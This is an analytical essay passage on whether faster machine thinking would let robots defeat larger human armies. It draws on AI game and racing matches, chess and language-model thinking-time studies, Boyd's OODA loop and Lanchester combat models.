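To test whether slowness explains a defeat, researchers can give the weaker player more time or slow the stronger player down. They have done both, mostly with games, because in a game they can change one side's speed and leave everything else alone. If people lose to machines because they think too slowly, they should stop losing once the machine is as slow as they are.

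### Machines slowed to a human pace

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI built a team of five neural networks, OpenAI Five, to play it. An early version reacted in 80 milliseconds, about a third of the time a person needs. Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds and saw no evidence that the team played differently. It attributed the team's strength more to coordination than to reflexes. OpenAI (2018) reported that the slowed team won the match two games to one against players in the top 0.05 percent, four of whom had played professionally. It lost one game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it.

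The final version was about as slow. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the game runs at 30 frames a second. The networks observe every fourth frame, and the game advances another four frames while they compute a response. They therefore react to an unexpected event after 5 to 8 frames, or 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person. In April 2019 this version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although that counts 3,140 games abandoned by the humans as wins.

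So a machine with hardly any advantage in reaction time beat OG, the best human team. Eight months earlier, with equally fast reactions, it had lost to two strong teams at the game's world championship, and it improved through training. OpenAI also trained a second version from scratch on the final form of the game, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Both versions played in the same environment with the same delay, so the difference between them was entirely skill.

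The test controlled only latency, however. The networks still took in information far faster than a person can. At every step they received about 16,000 numbers describing everything their team could see, while a human has to click around the map to find the same information. OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let one player control several units.

StarCraft II is a harder case, because each player can command hundreds of units and the number of actions matters as well as the delay. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each, and many people attributed the wins to superhuman speed and accuracy. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* concludes that this explanation is mostly correct, but adds that counting actions per minute isn't enough. A fair comparison also has to account for mouse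 accuracy, control of the game's camera, and the difference between actions in combat and elsewhere.

DeepMind then agreed stricter limits with professional players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a version of AlphaStar that could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Professionals make more than 300 a minute, according to Scientific American, though many of a human's clicks are redundant. AlphaStar needed about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice a surprise. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 active players. An earlier stage of the program, which had only learnt to imitate recorded human games, ranked above 84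 percent, and further training accounts for the rise.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with different speed caps, on one map and for less time. Lower caps made the program much weaker, so speed matters in StarCraft. But higher caps also made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small fights and learned fewer strategies. Longer training might have removed that effect.

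In the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player argued that the whole debate about speed was misguided, because being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast. A weak player needs seconds to find the next move, so a professional's quickness must come from skill.

The most direct test of reaction time comes from Gran Turismo, a realistic PlayStation driving game. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a program called GT Sophy that responds in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 usually given for professional athletes. The researchers delayed the program's perception by 100, 200 and then 250 milliseconds, retrained it each time, and had it drive alone against the clock on the track where its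 lead over humans was smallest. It set a superhuman lap time with every delay.

GT Sophy's advantage lay in how it took corners. Igor Fraga, a champion, gained a little on it by braking later, but then couldn't take the corner as fast. He said human drivers had never realised its line was possible. Valerio Gallo, another champion, lost to it in July 2021, with a lap of 114.466 seconds to its 114.249. During that contest he could watch a "ghost" of its car as he drove, and he later cut his time to 114.181, faster than the lap that had beaten him. Practice may have helped too, but his reactions can hardly have changed. GT Sophy remained far more consistent, with an average lap about as fast as the best human lap on record.

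The test with added delay involved no other cars, and fast reactions could matter more in traffic. But in July 2021, four GT Sophy cars lost a team event to four human drivers by 86 points to 70, despite reacting about eight times as fast. Wurman and colleagues then changed the training, enlarged the network and added better practice opponents, and GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 points to 52.

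Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) describes a 2025 version of the program that relies on a camera view and motion sensors, whereas the original received the exact positions of nearby cars from the game. The newer version still won races after starting last of 20 cars. On one track it did better than the original because it could see which way the other cars were pointing.

A machine does lose if it is slow enough. In an informal experiment in 2024, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo played a text version of StarCraft II against the game's easiest built-in opponent. It took about six seconds to answer and won ten games out of ten. When the experimenter delayed its answers by about 12 more seconds, it won nine games. With a delay of 18 seconds it won seven, with 25 it won two, and with 31 it won none. The model was just as capable and its orders were still sensible, but they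 arrived too late.

This result supports the claim that humans would lose because they think too slowly, at least when the difference in speed is large. A few hundredths of a second made little difference between OpenAI Five and OG, but half a minute was enough to make GPT-3.5 fail. Human commanders facing robots that thought a thousand times faster would be closer to GPT-3.5's position than to OG's.

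### Where the machines got their skill

A defender of the explanation claim could also point out that these machines were limited to human reaction times only during the match. In training, GT Sophy typically did more than 45,000 hours of driving, the equivalent of five years without a break, in about ten days, so its skill may have been a product of speed.

GT Sophy gained experience faster than a person could because many copies of it practiced at once. Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so no single copy could practice faster than a person. The program ran on 10 to 20 consoles with up to 20 cars on each, and a single network learned from all of them. OpenAI ran its practice games of Dota at about half the normal speed, because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

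These machines got enormous throughput in training by playing many games at once, without any single game going faster. A thousand people could also practise side by side, but they couldn't pool their experience in one brain, so this part of the human disadvantage again comes from the difficulty of copying knowledge.

### Drones against human champions

Drone racing should reward fast reactions more than almost any other contest. Pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and they steer through gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three human champions on a 75-metre indoor lap. Swift won 5 of 9 races against the first champion, 4 of 7 against the second and 6 of 9 against the third.

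Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to sensor input, while expert pilots take about 220. At 22 metres per second, roughly the top speed on that track, a drone flies almost five metres before a human's response takes effect and less than one metre before Swift's does.

On average, Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the humans. Its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time, so the quick start accounts for perhaps a quarter of the lead.

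The rest of Swift's advantage is harder to attribute to either speed or skill. Swift made tighter turns, found the shortest line and flew closer to the limits of its motors. In the hardest manoeuvre, a dive back through a lower gate, the humans were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to optimise over a longer stretch of the course, whereas human pilots plan at most about one gate ahead. That would be a difference in skill, but a drone that can correct its course sooner can also fly closer to a gate, so faster reactions may have made some of the better flying possible. Testing this would require racing Swift with a 220-millisecond delay.

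Both sides had advantages in sensing. Swift could measure its own acceleration, which the pilots couldn't feel from the ground, but the pilots' cameras refreshed 120 times a second and Swift's only 30. Swift lost ten races. It was slower in two of them and hit a gate or the other drone in the other eight. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift had no information about its opponent and flew just as aggressively when it was ahead.

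Swift's makers set the terms of its races, but an outside body organised the knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi that a drone from Delft University of Technology won in April 2025. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first time an AI-controlled drone beat a human pilot in an international competition. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the drone had a single camera and a very small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, which sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It flew two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. None of its three opponents, all world champions, recorded a finishing time, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. Pilots who finished their heats took between 19 and about 24 seconds, though a pilot whose opponent has already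 crashed has little reason to hurry.

The other AI teams at the tournament are better evidence about reaction speed. The organisers gave every team the same type of drone, so all of them had the same camera and a machine's quick reactions. Two teams, KAIST and Fly for Future, recorded no time against human pilots who finished. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), a paper by the builders of another rival to the Delft drone, reports that their drone reached only 43 kilometres an hour in the main time trial. The Delft drone reached 100. If a machine's reactions were enough to beat a champion, these drones should have done much better.

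The same is true of full-size racing cars. A computer can respond to a skid sooner than any human driver, but the best driverless cars were still a few seconds slower than human drivers in September 2026, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026).

### Dogfights, simulated and real

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which programs from eight teams fought simulated F-16 dogfights using only guns. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

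Many of the program's hits came while the two aircraft flew almost straight at each other, when the chance to shoot lasts only a moment. Quick reactions and very precise aim must have helped. But the program also had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has. It took head-on shots that air force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide, and it was in no danger of dying. We can't tell from the score which of these advantages mattered most.

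Reports from tests with real aircraft are less lopsided. In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not publish a score. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and said the AI was roughly even with a very experienced pilot. The AI could react faster than the pilot, so either that advantage was small at this range or the pilot made up for it in other ways.

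Reaction time matters less as the distance between aircraft grows. In May and June 2025, the Swedish company Saab let an AI from the German firm Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in practice fights at long range, where the pilots can't see each other. Such a fight can last minutes, so saving a fifth of a second on each response matters much less than knowing when to fire and when to turn away. Fast reactions therefore explain defeat well at close range but poorly at longer range, unless the machine also uses the extra time to think of better tactics.

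### More time for the weaker player

Chess is the best place to measure what extra thinking time is worth. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points higher than the opponent can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 50 points gives 57 percent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent.

Andreas Strangmüller, who runs a rating list for chess programs, had Komodo, one of the strongest programs of the mid-2010s, play against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. Going from 10 to 20 seconds per game raised its rating by about 140 points. Each further doubling added less, and the eighth, to more than 40 minutes per game, added only about 50. One reason for the decline is that strong players draw more often, so extra strength wins fewer games.

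Humans also gain modestly from more thinking time. In 1996 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played between four and eight strong opponents at once. He had only a fraction of his usual time for each move, but his results were only about 100 rating points worse than in tournaments, or 35 to 50 points per doubling of thinking time. Gobet and Simon concluded that Kasparov relied much more on recognising familiar patterns than on looking ahead. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later concluded that looking ahead mattered more than Gobet and Simon had thought, after finding that grandmasters blundered about a third more often in fast games than in slow ones.

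This lets us estimate how much time an amateur would need to match Magnus Carlsen. A good club player is rated about 2,000 and Carlsen about 2,840. If each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points, the amateur would need 17 doublings, or about 130,000 times as long. For a player who normally has two hours for a game, that is 30 years of thinking without sleep. The estimate is generous to the amateur, because each doubling would add less than the last, as it did for Komodo. The amateur's skill would also change over years of thinking. Extra time could therefore replace Carlsen's skill in principle, but the amateur's disadvantage is better described as a lack of skill than as slowness.

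In 2018 DeepMind matched AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. It still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which meant examining one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's, but it began to lose when it had much less time than that. AlphaZero won by better judging which positions were worth examining, but not by using less computing, since it did far more calculation on each position and ran on special chips.

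A program can even play chess well without looking ahead. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play this way, using Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But Stockfish had searched through a great many future moves to produce those evaluations.

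Andy Jones measured this trade-off in 2021, using programs that played the board game Hex on small boards. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength using about a fifteenth of the computation per move. So skill is partly the result of thinking done in advance. This gives some support to the claim that slow thinking would explain a human defeat, since a side that thinks faster could build up skill sooner. But that would be little help to an army that had to start thinking after the war began.

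### Language models that think for longer

Experimenters can give a language model more computation per question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this method well known. Its score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose by a similar amount each time OpenAI multiplied the computation by the same factor, much as chess strength rises with each doubling of thinking time.

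In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested whether extra thinking could make up for a weaker model. On easy and medium mathematics problems, a small model given more computation could beat one 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped very little, and it was more effective to use the resources on a better model.

Another way to use more time is to try again. Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and 56 percent when it had 250 attempts and only one had to work. But the researchers had tests that showed whether a fix worked. On mathematics problems without such a check, they had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the results stopped improving after about 100 attempts. Repeated attempts would help a general less than they helped with the software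 bugs, because a general can't test 250 plans against the real enemy and keep the one that works.

Extending a single line of reasoning can also stop helping. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Its AIME score rose from 50 to 57 percent but stopped improving after about six extensions, and too many could make its reasoning repetitive. Later that year Aryo Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added, which distracted certain models more the longer they reasoned.

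Those models were from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 can work usefully for much longer. They also need less time to match the older models' performance, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 showed. When extra time stops helping depends on the thinker's skill, so it changes with each new model. None of these experiments suggests that a poor model could catch up with a good one on every problem if given enough time.

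In 2024, the testing organisation METR compared human experts with AI agents on the same seven problems in machine-learning research. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the people. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved a lot since, so the time limits at which humans catch up are out of date. But it makes sense that a faster mind would do best against a better one when the deadline is short. If robots thought faster than humans but no better, the claim that humans lost because they think too slowly would be most convincing for wars that ended quickly.

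### Equal forces and known rules

All the head-to-head contests began with roughly equal forces: the drivers had comparable cars, the drones had similar motors, and both Dota teams had five heroes. This ruled out most other causes, so when a human lost, the cause had to be thinking, sensing, control or luck. Such contests can help separate the effects of speed and skill, but they can't show how much either would matter against an enemy with ten times as many robots or thicker armour.

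The machines were also trained for a known contest. They could practice in the game itself or in a close simulation of the race, where winning was exactly defined and losing did no harm. An army can't practice a particular war thousands of times against the real enemy. Swift's vision could also fail if the lighting differed from the lighting in training, while human pilots coped with such changes. The pilots could also hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flew.

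Human players often had little chance to learn. When OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's anonymous games don't measure how well it would hold up against opponents who could study it. If people survived the opening of a long war, they would have time to look for the robots' weaknesses, but the robots would also be studying people.

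StarCraft's designers set its pace to suit human hands, so DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 actions every five seconds. Removing the cap would have changed the nature of the game. The capped matches show that a machine can beat nearly all human players without superhuman speed. An army of robots in a real war would have no such cap, so any advantage in speed would add to its advantage in skill.

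## How much an army gains when its decisions take no time

How much an army gains from faster decisions depends on how much of its time it spends deciding. Even if its commanders decided instantly, it would still have to find the enemy, pass on orders and move. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, gave the best-known account of this cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

*A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of Boyd's briefing slides, describes a repeated sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. For example, a pilot observes another aircraft, orients by using training and experience to work out what it is doing, decides how to respond, and acts. The response changes the situation, so the pilot must observe again. Boyd wrote that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". By the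 time the adversaries have answered one move, they face another, so their picture of the fight never matches what is happening and they become confused.

One of his examples is the American F-86 fighter, which fought the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea. The MiG climbed better, but the F-86's pilots had a wider view, and its powered controls let them switch from one manoeuvre to the next more quickly. These were advantages in observing and acting. Pilots on both sides presumably thought at about the same speed.

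Many people have reduced Boyd's theory to the claim that the side with the faster decision loop wins. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls this an oversimplification. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, says Boyd never claimed that a faster loop gave a decisive advantage. The simple version is still worth testing because it is the military form of the claim that speed alone is enough to win.

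### The share of the cycle that goes into thinking

The time for one cycle is

T = S + D + C + A,

where S is the time for sensing, D for deciding (including Boyd's orienting), C for communicating and A for acting. Let f be the share of the cycle that goes into deciding, so f = D/T. If deciding becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

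As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero, so the gain can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Whatever part of the process remains slow is the bottleneck, which limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

Two invented cases illustrate the range. In the first, a warship has to intercept a missile. Its radar takes one second to detect the missile, the crew takes 18 seconds to identify it and decide to fire, and passing on the order and launching take half a second each. Deciding takes 18 of the 20 seconds, so f = 0.9, and a crew that decided instantly would be ten times as fast. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would come six kilometres closer in 20 seconds but only 600 metres closer in two, so slow thinking could easily explain the loss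 of this ship.

In the second case, an armoured brigade, with several thousand soldiers and hundreds of vehicles, has to move to a new position. Scouting takes four hours, deciding three, passing on orders three, and the move 20, so f = 0.1. With instant decisions, the brigade would take 27 hours instead of 30, making it only 1.11 times as fast.

| Share of the cycle spent deciding | Gain if deciding is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
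|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In every row, thinking ten times faster saves nine-tenths of the time that unlimited speed would save. Going from a thousand times human speed to a million would save both the ship and the brigade very little more time.

The gain also depends on where we say the cycle ends. If the ship's interceptor flies for 20 seconds to reach the missile, and we count those seconds as acting, f falls to 0.45 and instant decisions make the cycle only 1.8 times as fast.

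Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, writes that a division, which is larger than a brigade, apparently needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. That makes f one-third and the largest possible gain 1.5. Storr used the figures to argue against Boyd's loop. He reasoned that if the loop were real, a division could never respond in less than 36 hours, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War responded much faster. He concluded that armies have no loop and that they observe, orient and act all the time but make decisions only occasionally.

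If Storr is right, instant planning might be worth even less than the formula suggests. A division that plans tomorrow's operation while carrying out today's finishes one operation every 24 hours, whether the planning takes 12 hours or no time. Instant planning would still let the staff wait until the last moment and plan with newer information.

The formula can also underestimate the gain, because it keeps the other parts of the cycle fixed. A fast mind might plan the brigade's march so that fewer vehicles queue at a bridge, which would shorten the move. It might also send troops towards several likely places before the scouts reported. But these savings come from better decisions, and a slower staff could make the same decisions with enough warning.

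People can also shorten the cycle by making decisions in advance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how crews do this on warships with the Aegis combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour, which the captain can later activate. If such preparation cut the decision time in the invented case from 18 seconds to two, the whole cycle would take four seconds, and a ship that decided instantly would be only twice as fast. Preparation helps much less against an attack that the board didn't foresee.

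### Outnumbered ten to one

To find out who wins, we need a model of how a faster cycle increases the other side's losses. The classic one comes from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. He pointed out that in battles with swords, a general with twice as many men could seldom use them all at once, because each man fought the one in front of him. With rifles, everyone in range can fire together, so the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people.

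Suppose R robots fight H humans. Each robot knocks out r humans per hour, and each human knocks out h robots per hour. Then

dH/dt = −rR
dR/dt = −hH.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives hH dH = rR dR, and integrating both sides shows that rR² − hH² keeps the same value throughout the battle. If that value is positive at the start, the robots can't be the side that runs out, because with R at zero it would be negative. So the robots win when

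rR² > hH².

Under the square law, fighting strength grows with the square of numbers but only in direct proportion to the effectiveness of each fighter. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2006) gives an example in which one side has twice as many units and the other side's units are three times as effective. The larger side wins because two squared is more than three.

Lanchester explained why with an example in which he supposed that one machine gunner could do as much damage as 16 riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen would take 250 gunners, rather than about 63 (1,000 divided by 16), because the enemy would aim at each gunner all the shots it would otherwise have spread over four riflemen. Each gunner would therefore survive only a quarter as long.

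Robots outnumbered ten to one would therefore need 100 times the effectiveness per unit. If effectiveness is proportional to the number of cycles completed, and deciding takes three-quarters of each cycle, instant decisions make each robot four times as effective. That offsets being outnumbered by only two to one. Even in the missile case, where deciding takes 90 percent of the cycle, the tenfold gain offsets only about 3.2 to one. Deciding would have to take 99 percent of the cycle for instant decisions to offset ten to one.

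If 1,000 of these robots fought 10,000 humans, with both sides equal in everything but speed, the humans would win with 9,798 survivors. If the robots thought at human speed, 9,950 humans would survive. Unlimited speed therefore increases human losses about fourfold, from 50 to 202, but the robots still lose every machine.

### Better shots and first shots

Speed can also help in a battle in ways that counting cycles leaves out. A robot with time to spare between shots could aim more carefully. If one human shot in four hits and every robot shot does, the robots gain another factor of four, and the combined factor of 16 offsets being outnumbered four to one. Robots could also coordinate their targets so that no two waste shots on the same soldier. They could take cover sooner, which would lower h, and halving h helps as much as doubling r. Robots that also halved h would reach a factor of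 32, enough to offset being outnumbered about 5.7 to one. These gains have limits too, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The square law averages over many exchanges of fire, but some fights end with the first shot. Suppose a robot and a soldier come face to face in a room, each certain to hit and kill with one bullet, and the soldier fires after 250 milliseconds. The robot wins every time if it fires after 200 milliseconds, so firing after one millisecond instead gives it no further advantage.

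Real reaction times vary, so a safe lead has to be somewhat larger. If each side's times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the faster side wins about 88 percent of these duels with an average lead of 50 milliseconds and about 99 percent with a lead of 100, and increasing the lead beyond 150 adds almost nothing.

Distance can also cancel the robot's lead. A rifle bullet takes more than a third of a second to cover 300 metres. Even if the robot fires the instant the two see each other, the soldier has time to fire back before the bullet arrives, and both may be hit. The robot would know when to dodge, but its motors would still need time to move its body out of the way.

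The number of soldiers the robot faces at once also matters. If ten soldiers entered the room one at a time, the robot would beat them all. If they entered together, the robot would still decide instantly, but its gun fires only ten shots a second. It would shoot three soldiers in the quarter second they need to react, and then the other seven would shoot back.

People already fight at close range without much deliberate thought. Feldman and colleagues divide an unarmed fight into a phase in which the opponents assess each other and a phase of rapid strikes. In the second phase, fighters rely on trained reflexes because stopping to think would leave them open to attack. These reflexes can only repeat what the fighter has practised. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would experience a punch lasting a fifth of a second as more than three minutes. It could use that time to invent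 a new response, provided its body could carry it out in time.

### When numbers count for less

The square law assumes that both sides aim at targets they can see and that all of their forces are in contact. When gunners shell a wood without seeing the enemy, each shell is likely to hit more soldiers if the wood contains more of them, so the larger side's numbers also help its enemy. If both sides fire this way, fighting strength grows in proportion to numbers instead of their square, and a force outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times the effectiveness to match its enemy.

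MacKay suggests that a small but greatly superior force may fight a battle of this kind even with aimed fire, because it finds targets everywhere while most of its enemies aren't in a position to fire at it. Robots that are outnumbered ten to one but 40 times as effective would lose under the square law. In MacKay's version, only about 14 percent of the humans are left by the time half the robots are destroyed, and the remaining robots can win even if the square law applies from then on. If the robots had only the fourfold gain from faster decisions, 82 percent of the humans would still be fighting when half the robots were destroyed.

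Real battles don't follow either law closely. The square law seems to fit the 1943 tank battle of Kursk rather poorly, and MacKay notes that researchers have found very different results from different battles. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat doesn't follow the square law either, and that attack and defence follow different patterns. The mathematician D. S. Hartley analysed a range of battles, and the values MacKay reports from that work imply that fighting strength grows only with numbers to the power of 0.7, so numbers would matter less than effectiveness.

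| Fighting strength grows with | Effectiveness needed at ten to one | Odds offset by a fourfold gain | Odds offset by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of numbers | 100 times | 2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Numbers | 10 times | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Numbers to the power of 0.7 | 5 times | 7 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

The two-to-one answer depends heavily on the square law. If Hartley's values held for robots, and deciding took nine-tenths of the cycle, an army could defeat a much larger one through speed alone. But MacKay warns that such fits are little use for predicting a particular battle. They are probably least reliable at odds of ten to one, because few modern armies have fought at close to those odds.

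### Fighting the enemy in pieces

Fast decisions could also help an army choose which part of the enemy to fight. In MacKay's example, the side that is three times as effective loses a single battle against an enemy with twice its numbers. But if it can split the larger side in half and fight the halves one after the other, it wins both battles and keeps nearly 60 percent of its force. Boyd says that Napoleon won some of his early campaigns by beating fractions of a superior enemy in turn.

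Splitting an army into N equal parts that each fight alone divides its fighting strength by N. To win, robots that were outnumbered ten to one and had a fourfold gain from faster decisions would need to catch the humans split into more than 25 parts. A fast mind would notice sooner than a human that an enemy had spread itself too thinly, but its forces would also have to move fast enough to reach each part before the others could help. The humans could make this harder by staying together.

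### Tempo and confusion

Boyd would probably have considered much of this arithmetic irrelevant, because he wanted to make the enemy unable to fight back, and faster shooting was only one way to do that. In Lanchester's terms, confusion lowers h. If only one human in 25 could still fight effectively, h would be 25 times lower. Combined with the fourfold gain from speed, that would give the robots the factor of 100 they need. This is probably the best case for the sufficiency claim, because no formula limits how much confusion speed can cause.

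The enemy sees only what an army does. If a robot commander changes its mind a million times while its trucks drive to a crossroads, the humans see only the trucks' movement. Boyd's recipe for causing confusion in air combat includes quick sensors, disguised signatures, fast weapons and aircraft that can turn and accelerate sharply, but it does not list faster thinking separately. He attributed the Mongols' victories over larger armies to better leadership, intelligence, communications and mobility, as well as to propaganda and terror.

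Boyd also wanted fighters to act irregularly. Richards explains that a commander first does what the opponent expects and then suddenly does something else, which requires understanding the opponent and sometimes a lot of patience. Insurgents often slow a war down on purpose. Richards makes a similar point about car designers, who can finish sooner by delaying decisions until they're sure they won't have to reverse them. The brigade in the invented case couldn't get its scouts back any sooner by thinking faster. It could decide instantly, drive 20 hours in the wrong direction and be much worse off than if it had waited four hours for them.

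Greenwood and Hoffman accept much of Boyd's theory and say they are committed to manoeuvre warfare, the approach he helped to spread. But in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, they object to his contempt for battles of attrition, which they say are sometimes unavoidable. If two armies have to wear each other down, the side with more troops and ammunition can be slow to decide and still win.

Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) is much more hostile, arguing that Boyd and his followers built their theory partly on misleading accounts by German generals after the Second World War. Boyd did quote one of those generals, Günther Blumentritt, as saying, "Each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage." *Opportunity Lost*, Brown's review of the book, still credits Boyd with lasting contributions to aircraft design and a deep influence on the US Marine Corps. If Robinson is right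 about the history, speed might still cause confusion, but the theory would have fewer good examples behind it.

### How armies use what they have

Richards reports that, by the political scientist Stephen Biddle's count, the larger force has won only about 60 percent of battles since 1900, and the more technologically advanced force about half. If the square law alone decided battles, the larger force should have won far more often.

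Biddle's explanation is force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of his book *Military Power* (2004), sets out the argument. By 1914 firepower was so deadly that large numbers of soldiers couldn't survive in the open, and later technology has mostly extended the range at which exposure is fatal. Successful armies reduce their exposure by using cover and concealment, spreading out, firing to keep enemy soldiers' heads down, and letting small units move independently. They also combine infantry, tanks and artillery so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, and they keep reserves behind the front.

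An army that spreads out and hides well reduces how much a fast enemy gains from its speed. A robot that can aim in a millisecond gains nothing from that speed while its target is hidden behind a wall. It spends most of its cycle finding the soldier, so f is small. Spreading out and hiding also make the square law fit less well, because the law assumes that everyone can aim at everyone else.

But robots could use the same methods, perhaps better. Small units that move independently need junior leaders who can make good decisions quickly, and armies struggle to train enough of them. A robot army could copy one good leader into every squad. That would be an advantage in skill more than speed, but a squad leader choosing between two alleys under fire would benefit from both.

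Biddle's percentages can't rule out a victory through overwhelming speed, because every army he counted had human commanders. Weaker armies also tend to avoid battles they expect to lose, which makes numbers and technology look less important than they are. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post about the book, adds that he allows for cases where numbers or technology overwhelm better tactics. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had such superior equipment that it would probably have won however either side used its forces. Robots might have that kind of superiority over humans, but it would come largely from sensors, armour and weapons, which somebody has to build however quickly the robots design them.

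## Decision speed in recent wars and military exercises

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which machines have taken over so much of the fighting that the human mind can't keep pace with it. Commanders would move from being "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to being "on the loop", where a person supervises and keeps the final authority but takes no part in most decisions.

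The idea came more from a game than from any war. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Kania reports that the match led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Go is a strange model for a war of speed, though, because players take turns and thinking faster doesn't give anyone an extra move. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, from the American research organisation CNA, finds that most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command, especially of strategy, with only limited control of machines in tactical fighting, though a minority disagree.

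The American version is hyperwar, which John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, set out in a 2017 article. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. Husain and Allen expect people to give broad instructions while machines plan and carry out the mission, making thousands of decisions. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain say that the time needed to complete Boyd's loop could fall almost to zero, and that an opponent who had to keep up would suffer a moral collapse. But only the time spent deciding can shrink that far, because a drone still has to fly to its target.

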